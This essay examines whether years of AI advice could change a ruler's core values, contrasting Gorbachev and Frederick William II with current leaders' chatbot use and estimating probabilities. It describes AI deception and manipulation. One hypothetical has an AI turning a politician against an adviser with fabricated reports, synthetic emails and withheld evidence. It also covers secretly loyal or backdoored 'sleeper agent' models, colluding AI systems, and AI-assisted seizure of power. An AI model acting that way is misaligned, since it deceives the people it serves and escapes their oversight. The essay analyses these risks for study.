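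Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist, argued in 1994 that Gorbachev had been an "uncommitted thinker" on security. He had made his career in regional administration and agriculture, so he had few settled opinions about nuclear strategy or relations with the West. He also badly wanted to reform the economy, which military spending was draining, so he had a motive to learn. By Stein's account, he learned by trying a step, watching what happened and revising his ideas, and failures such as the war in Afghanistan and resistance to reform within the party pushed him to look further.

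Jeffrey Checkel, who also studied the case in the 1990s, traced the new ideas to researchers at institutes in Moscow, who had spent years developing a view of world politics that relied less on class struggle. Their ideas had little effect until a leader with serious problems went looking for solutions. In Checkel's account, the advisers mattered, but they succeeded largely because the ruler was ready to listen.

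The most influential of them was Alexander Yakovlev, the Soviet ambassador to Canada. When Gorbachev toured Canadian farms in 1983, the two men went for a walk while waiting for their host and, by Yakovlev's account, discovered how much they agreed about what was wrong at home. Gorbachev soon helped bring him back to Moscow to run one of the institutes, and later promoted him to the party's top leadership. So Gorbachev chose Yakovlev partly because they already agreed. Gorbachev also had earlier reasons to doubt the Soviet system. Stalin's police had arrested both his grandfathers, and a close friend from university, Zdeněk Mlynář, had become one of the leaders of the Czechoslovak reforms that Soviet tanks crushed in 1968.

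It is harder to say whether Gorbachev's core values changed. His beliefs certainly did, because in 1985 he thought the Soviet system could be repaired, and so did his political principles. In *The Gorbachev Factor*, the historian Archie Brown argues that Gorbachev set out to reform the system and by 1988 had decided to replace it. This change outlasted his advisers' influence. In the winter of 1990 he turned to hardliners and Yakovlev lost influence, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius. By April Gorbachev was negotiating a looser union with the leaders of the republics, and ten years after losing office he led a small social democratic party.

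Gorbachev made one of the largest changes of course of any modern ruler, but his core values may have changed little. He was reluctant to use violence on a large scale throughout his time in power, and biographers trace this to his childhood under war and terror. On this reading, his concern for people's lives stayed roughly the same, and he came to see that the system he led was incompatible with it. That would match the pattern among the Italian voters whose political principles changed while their basic values did not.

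### Frederick William II and the Rosicrucians

Frederick William II of Prussia looks more like a ruler captured by his advisers. His uncle and predecessor, Frederick the Great, mocked religion, thought poorly of his heir and kept him away from government business. During a military campaign in 1778 and 1779, the prince became close to a Saxon officer, Johann Rudolf von Bischoffwerder. Bischoffwerder belonged to the Rosicrucians, a secret society that mixed Christian piety with alchemy and opposed the rationalism then fashionable in Berlin. The prince joined in 1781. Another member, Johann Christoph Wöllner, a former pastor whom Frederick the Great had called a scheming priest, began giving him private lectures on government and religion.

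In 1786 the prince became king, at 41, and both men gained power. Wöllner took charge of religious affairs in July 1788 and within a week issued an edict that forbade Protestant clergy to depart from their churches' official doctrines. A censorship edict followed in December. In 1794 the government rebuked the philosopher Immanuel Kant for his writings on religion, and he promised not to publish on the subject while the king lived. Stories from the court describe séances in which the advisers had actors or ventriloquists impersonate the spirits of dead heroes.

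There are good reasons to doubt the traditional account that the king was little more than a tool of his advisers. He had sought religious consolation before he had any power, and he found it in a society whose outlook was the opposite of his uncle's. He made Wöllner a minister because they already agreed. By 1794 the king was the more zealous of the two. He complained that Wöllner had been too lenient with unorthodox professors, and he took away one of Wöllner's other offices so that Wöllner could concentrate on religion. His advisers may have changed him so much that he became more zealous than they were, or the zeal may have been his own from the start. Both explanations fit his behaviour in 1794, and the evidence from the 1770s is too thin to decide between them.

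His unrelated decisions are more informative. If the Rosicrucians had moved him strongly towards tradition and conformity, the change should have shown up across his government. Yet he abolished his uncle's hated state monopolies on coffee and tobacco, ended a humiliating tax on Jewish travellers and in 1794 brought in a legal code drafted by Enlightenment jurists. Even the religious edict confirmed the toleration of several minorities, and Christopher Clark's history of Prussia, *Iron Kingdom*, treats the edict partly as an attempt to keep the peace between churches. The advisers disliked the king's long-standing mistress, Wilhelmine Enke, but never ended her influence.

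Broadly, Bischoffwerder and Wöllner gave the king false beliefs about spirits and remedies, strengthened a religious leaning he already had and turned it into law. He was therefore partly misinformed, and it is doubtful that his advisers changed his core values. After the king died in 1797, his son soon dismissed Wöllner and stopped enforcing the edict.

In both cases, the rulers sought out the people who influenced them. This weakens the idea that an adviser can convert a resistant ruler, but the advisers still mattered. Without Wöllner, the king's piety might have remained a private matter. Historians also choose which cases to write about, so we hear much more about rulers whom favourites seemed to control than about the many who listened to a favourite for years without changing.

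### Leaders who already use AI

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT and the French system Le Chat, for a second opinion. His questions included "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" His spokesman said Kristersson did not share sensitive information with the tools. Critics objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT and warned that such systems reflect their builders' views.

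Other governments have given AI a more formal role. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement, though its task was to handle contracts, not to advise him.

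In Britain, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. An adviser could answer such questions about facts and publicity for years with little chance to influence a minister's values. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view may even protect him from persuasion. None of these cases shows a leader asking an AI whether he was governing well or what he should care about. But leaders would be unlikely to announce such conversations, so the lack of news reports is weak evidence that they don't take place.

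### An adviser unlike a courtier

Bischoffwerder could be with the king only part of the time. He slept, travelled on diplomatic missions and had enemies who used his absences. An AI adviser is available even in the middle of the night, when a ruler who can't sleep may most want to talk and has nobody else to talk to. Courtiers fought over access to the ruler, which an AI on her phone already has.

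An AI with stored conversations could also compare every argument it has made to a ruler over ten years with the decisions that followed, while a human adviser would remember only some of them. This record would greatly help anyone trying to manipulate the ruler. It could equally help a president who asked to see what she had said about detention in her first month and where she had since departed from it. Few human advisers would dare to show her this or remember her words accurately enough to do so.

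Outsiders can also use the records. Journalists have read what a British minister asked ChatGPT, but nobody can now read what Bischoffwerder told the king in private. An investigator who suspected that an AI had steered a president could search the logs for a pattern, if someone had kept them and a court or parliament could obtain them. Neither condition is likely to hold in a dictatorship.

A courtier's ambition is usually visible. Wöllner wanted to run the religious department and wrote to Bischoffwerder about it before the old king died, and rivals could point to such motives when they warned against him. An AI has no title or estate to gain, and whoever controls it may want a great deal without ever having to meet the ruler.

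Courtiers also disagreed with one another. Gorbachev heard Yakovlev argue for democracy and his security chief argue for force, and when he leaned too far towards one group, he could return to the other. A president whose chief of staff, generals and finance minister all rely on the same AI system she does could replace them all and get the same advice from their successors. The next president might inherit the system too. Frederick William III could undo his father's religious policy by dismissing one minister, because the policy was so closely tied to that minister. To remove the AI's influence, a new ruler would have to change a system the whole government depended on, and she might well rely on its advice about how to do so.

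## How likely AI-reshaped rulers are

A president who inherits her predecessor's AI system still has to face courts, newspapers and voters. One person or a small group with decisive power would face no such checks, because nobody in the country could block their decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could put someone in that position. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that obey one person could replace them all. Forethought argues that this could happen but does not estimate how often. The chance that anyone gains such power is a separate question from how AI advice would affect them afterwards.

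For such a ruler to end up with values that came from an AI adviser, she has to rely on its advice for years, and the advice has to lean the same way for most of that time without any rival source correcting it. Her core values then have to change for good, and by enough to affect major decisions.

### Years of reliance

Some leaders already seem to ask AI about more than facts. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* report that President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy while Musk was visiting the Oval Office. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. The United States seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and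 Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

This account relies on unnamed officials. If it is accurate, an AI can quickly earn a ruler's trust with a forecast that many human experts on Venezuela could also have made. Trump had also asked about his legacy, and no later event could prove Grok right or wrong about that.

Other politicians describe a narrower use. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew criticism in October 2026 for publishing an answer from Google's Gemini that supported him in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). US Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as public health insurance.

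Rulers have good reasons to go further. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. They include propaganda personalised over years and strategic AI advisers. An autocrat who used such an adviser to outwit his citizens would give it years of private access to himself.

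In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing (2026) adds that officials who distrust very capable AI will work more slowly than those who trust it, and will lose out to them. This pressure is weaker on a ruler with no rivals at home, though she may still have rivals abroad. A 50% to 90% chance that a ruler will rely on AI for years seems reasonable. The lower end allows for rulers who use AI only to check facts and those who trust no adviser.

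### A lean that lasts

An AI's advice could be biased because the AI has its own aims, because its developer intended the bias, or because training introduced it by accident. Rushing assumes for simplicity that the AI is trying hard to convince people of specific falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because a foreign state has tampered with its training. Nobody knows how common such systems would be. Forethought notes that researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

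A developer's lean is easier to imagine lasting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Such a lean would survive every upgrade and might be very hard for the ruler's staff to detect.

Accidental biases could last too if developers keep making the same mistake. A company that wants its AI to be good at moral philosophy might have philosophers rate its arguments, but this would reward arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not they are correct. In the experiment with dilemmas, three companies' systems shifted people's values in the same direction without being instructed to, and a shared bias of this kind may be the reason.

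The Korean dispute is evidence against a steady lean. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, also asked Gemini about the cabinet meetings. Its answer included a warning that the justification for letting the agency chiefs attend could threaten their political neutrality, and she accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. An adviser whose opinions depend on how the question is phrased will mostly push rulers in the direction they were already going. That can still make their priorities more extreme, but a steady push towards somebody else's values is less likely. The probability of a lasting lean might therefore be 20% to 60%.

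### Whether anything corrects it

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is reassured about voters for two reasons. People whom a model persuades in one direction will probably also meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign, and whatever led them to their original belief is likely to influence them again. Both reasons apply to a ruler who has an opposition and a free press, but much less to one whose staff are AI systems and who no longer campaigns.

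In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, which answers a journalist's questions after the Korean dispute, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful people are, the more important it is that they belong to a network that holds their power to account. She sees "no simple way to surveil for good use" of AI. A ruler with decisive power has by definition escaped much of this network, so is less likely to have anyone who will correct the AI's advice.

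She could check the advice herself, but asking the same AI to justify it may backfire. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG. When they questioned a model's suggestions, it argued harder for them, even when the suggestions were wrong. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". Bryson suggests that looking up the sources a chatbot cites works better, because anyone can see whether they support the answer. But this takes time and staff, and the chatbot may not have based its answer on those sources.

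Rival AI systems are the most promising corrective. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent providers. Rushing doubts that this would be enough. Systems with different goals might still collude, or none might have been set up to check another's work. Even if two systems disagreed in front of the ruler, she might dismiss this as an ordinary glitch or rely more on her favourite. Rushing does accept that people could design good procedures for handling such disagreements.

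A rival AI is also less help to a ruler on questions of value than on questions of fact. She can send somebody to count how many detainees the police charged, but if the two systems disagree about how much liberty matters, she has only her own judgement, which the first system may have been shaping for years.

A small ruling group has an advantage over a single ruler because its members can notice when one of them has changed. They lose much of this advantage if they all consult the same AI system and change in the same way. For these reasons, the chance that nothing corrects the advice could be between 20% and 60%, and it would be lower in a country with an effective opposition.

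### Multiplying the chances

The chance of lasting, consequential value change is the hardest to estimate. Adults' values are mostly stable and most persuasion effects fade, which suggests a low figure, but long exposure to particular people and institutions has changed some adults for decades. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate people, but that long use of AI assistants and companions could open new ones. The estimate assumes that the ruler has already trusted an adviser with an uncorrected leaning for years. A figure of 5% makes sense if she resembles the average adult in a panel study, and 40% if she resembles a student in the Bennington study.

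All these figures are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Each is also conditional, so the 5% to 40% applies only to rulers for whom the other three conditions already hold. The last column of the table shows how the overall chance changes as one condition moves from the bottom to the top of its range while the others stay in the middle of theirs.

| Condition | Range | Middle | Overall chance if only this varies |
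|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler relies on AI advice for years | 50–90% | 70% | 1.8% to 3.2% |
| The advice leans steadily one way | 20–60% | 40% | 1.3% to 3.8% |
| No rival source corrects it | 20–60% | 40% | 1.3% to 3.8% |
| Core values change lastingly and alter major decisions | 5–40% | 22.5% | 0.6% to 4.5% |

Multiplying the four middle figures gives a 2.5% chance that a ruler becomes AI-reshaped. The four lowest figures give 0.1%, and the four highest give about 13%. Two reasonable people could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 130 without disagreeing wildly about any single condition.

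Value change contributes most to this gap, because its highest figure is eight times its lowest, compared with three times for the lean and for the lack of correction. The evidence also constrains it least. Journalists can find out whether leaders use AI, and researchers can test whether models lean, but nobody has measured what years of advice do to anyone's core values.

The simple product is too low if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose half of all such rulers have replaced their staff with one AI system from a single developer. For them, the chance of a steady lean is 70%, the chance that nothing corrects it is 70%, and the chance of value change is 35%. The other half use several providers and keep ministers who argue with them, so all three chances are 10%. Averaged across both groups, the chances are 40%, 40% and 22.5%, the same as the middle figures in the table. If the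 chance of reliance is 70% in both groups, about 12% of the first group become AI-reshaped and fewer than 0.1% of the second do. The overall chance is then 6%, more than twice the 2.5% from multiplying the averages.

Some links between the conditions lower the estimate. A ruler whose AI kept disagreeing with her priorities might replace it with a more agreeable one, so rulers would seldom rely on an AI that leans towards new values. I think the links that raise the estimate are stronger, because letting a single system take over most of a government's staff work makes several of the conditions more likely at once. But this is a guess about institutions that don't exist yet.

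### What human advisers could not do

Rushing argues that most people underestimate how persuasive very capable AI will be because they picture a salesman. He describes a busy politician whose AI wants to turn him against a longtime adviser. The AI tells him, in its usual helpful tone, that the adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report fabricated by the AI makes the adviser's foreign policy record look poor. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. The politician has learned to listen to the AI because he once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency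 repairs.

Rushing doesn't expect an AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and thinks it wouldn't need to. In his view, people usually believe what they have an incentive to believe, and a competent AI gives them strong incentives to trust it. It can also frame its requests to fit their existing beliefs and self-image. This argument supports the conditions about reliance and lack of correction, but does little to show that core values would change. The politician in Rushing's story still values loyalty as much as before, and that leads him to dismiss an honest man.

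A commenter on Rushing's post compared AI systems to technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their own field and have political biases. The commenter argued that politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but that this has not been deadly to democracies, and asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Rushing had no specific answer, but suggested that many individually harmless decisions might be catastrophic together. He added that human advisers have found it hard to influence many other decision makers at once, and that the politicians they advised still did nearly all the important thinking.

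The commenter's question is worth asking about values too. Teachers, employers and friends have changed people's values before, so an AI that changed a ruler's values would not be doing anything new. The difference would be how many people it advised and for how long. The commenter granted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable AI on every question of strategy, but objected to calling this persuasion. The distinction matters for a ruler because deferring to an AI need not change what she wants.

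Others in online debates about AI think that an AI would need only a modest advantage in persuasion. Lenin and Napoleon took over countries with ordinary human powers of persuasion, so a slightly more persuasive AI could presumably help a human ally do the same if it waited for a crisis. Critics reply that societies resist people who seek power and adapt to new tricks. This reply is much weaker when somebody already holds decisive power, because the AI has only one person to win over. If it won 55% of its disagreements with the ruler's other advisers, then after a thousand disagreements it would have won about 100 more than it lost. Whether this would change the ruler's values depends on whether small shifts add up, and most of the disagreements would be about policies rather than values.

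### Rulers who grow better and rulers who drift

An optimistic minority expects AI advice to improve rulers. They think much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear, greed and bad information rather than a wish to hurt people. In 1959, for instance, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat deliveries in a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined production afterwards. A ruler with an honest and very capable AI would have known better. If she also had no reason to fear a coup, and enough wealth to be generous at little cost, the goodwill that most people have towards others could grow more easily.

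Schwartz's work gives this view limited support, since a ruler who felt completely safe might come to care less about security and power. But the optimists' view also depends on the ruler wanting honest advice, and rulers have often preferred flatterers. Optimists reply that a ruler would have to ask such an AI to flatter her, and would remember having asked. Safety at home also hasn't reliably made rulers kind to people who can't resist them. Leopold II ruled Belgium under a constitution while his agents brutalised the people of the Congo.

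The optimists and those who fear persuasive AI therefore agree on the most uncertain condition, that years of advice from a capable AI would change what a ruler wants. They disagree about the direction of the change. If the optimists are right, AI would make some rulers better, and the 2.5% figure would include improvements as well as disasters. Anyone who thinks values barely move has to reject both views.

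A gloomier view is that an unchallenged ruler's values would drift unpredictably, whether or not anyone tried to change them. Most people revise their ideas when something goes wrong or somebody objects. A ruler who never met an obstacle would have little to push her towards wisdom or any other particular outcome. She might become absorbed in a religion, an art form or a grudge, and her AI could help her pursue it as far as she liked. Small early accidents, such as which book the AI happened to recommend, could then greatly affect her values.

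If this is right, it complicates the estimate. Suppose that 10% of unchallenged rulers would change their core values within ten years without any AI, and that 25% would do so with an AI adviser that leaned one way. The adviser would then be responsible for only 15 of those 25 percentage points. An outside observer who saw a ruler's values change could not easily tell whether the adviser had caused it. Removing the lean would not remove the risk either, since some rulers' values would still drift without it.

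### Rulers who are only misinformed

A ruler misinformed by AI can make terrible decisions even if her values don't change. For that to happen, a major decision only has to depend on something false that she learned from AI. Current AI systems change people's beliefs and attitudes fairly easily, so the chance that a false belief alters a major decision might be 50% to 90%, given the other conditions. If the other conditions keep the same ranges as before, the two outcomes compare as follows.

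| | AI-reshaped ruler | AI-misinformed ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Final condition | Core values change lastingly and alter major decisions (5–40%) | A false picture alters a major decision (50–90%) |
| All conditions at their lowest | 0.1% | 1% |
| All conditions in the middle | 2.5% | 8% |
| All conditions at their highest | 13% | 29% |

The same ranges may be too high for a misinformed ruler, because facts are easier to check than values, so correction should come more often. They may also be too low, because the AI doesn't need to lean one way for years, and a single false briefing at the wrong moment could be enough. Rushing similarly argues that an AI would need to succeed only occasionally, on specific decisions, while the people it advised might have to be constantly vigilant.

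Another reader, commenting under Rushing's post, described a British case that involved no intent to persuade. Police in the West Midlands helped keep supporters of an Israeli football club away from a match, citing an earlier visit to Britain by the team that an AI had made up. The error was corrected and the chief of the force left his job over it, but only after the match. A ruler with decisive power might face no similar inquiry.

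*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophical paper, explains why such a ruler couldn't just rely on good arguments. When an argument convinces a sensible person, that is normally some evidence for its conclusion. An ordinary adviser might convince the president 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If she starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, being convinced should raise her estimate to 80%. A superhuman persuader might convince her 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false, so being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 51%. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to distrust the argument without giving her any reason to think its conclusion false. She would have to discount all the AI's arguments, including those for true conclusions,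 or trust them all and believe falsehoods about as often as the AI argued for them.

Doubts about value change do almost nothing to lower the risk of a misinformed ruler. If a new study proved that no adviser could ever alter an adult's core values, the chance of an AI-reshaped ruler would fall from 2.5% to zero, but the chance of a misinformed ruler would stay at 8%. Rulers could still not safely rely on AI.

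The rarer outcome may still do as much damage, because better information would not undo it. An accurate report about the bombers could persuade a misinformed president to support the detention law again, but a president who had come to rank liberty first could believe the report and still let the law lapse. She would also choose ministers, a successor and new AI systems that suit her new priorities. Forethought warns that people who seized power with AI might stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future.

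Changed values could lead to more misguided rule than false beliefs, even if they are less likely, because they could last longer. If a false picture lasted three years on average before somebody corrected it, an 8% chance would amount to about a quarter of a year of misguided rule per ruler. If changed values lasted for the remaining twenty years of a reign, a 2.5% chance would amount to half a year. These durations, like the probabilities, are illustrative, and a misinformed ruler could do something irreversible in her first week.

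One outcome can also lead to the other. Suppose the AI's error went the other way, and for ten years it wrongly told the president that the bombers were planning new attacks. At first she would be misinformed, but her values would be the same. But people who live with danger come to care more about security, and she would have good reason to think she was in danger. An accurate report in the tenth year would correct her beliefs about the bombers, but could easily leave her new priorities in place.
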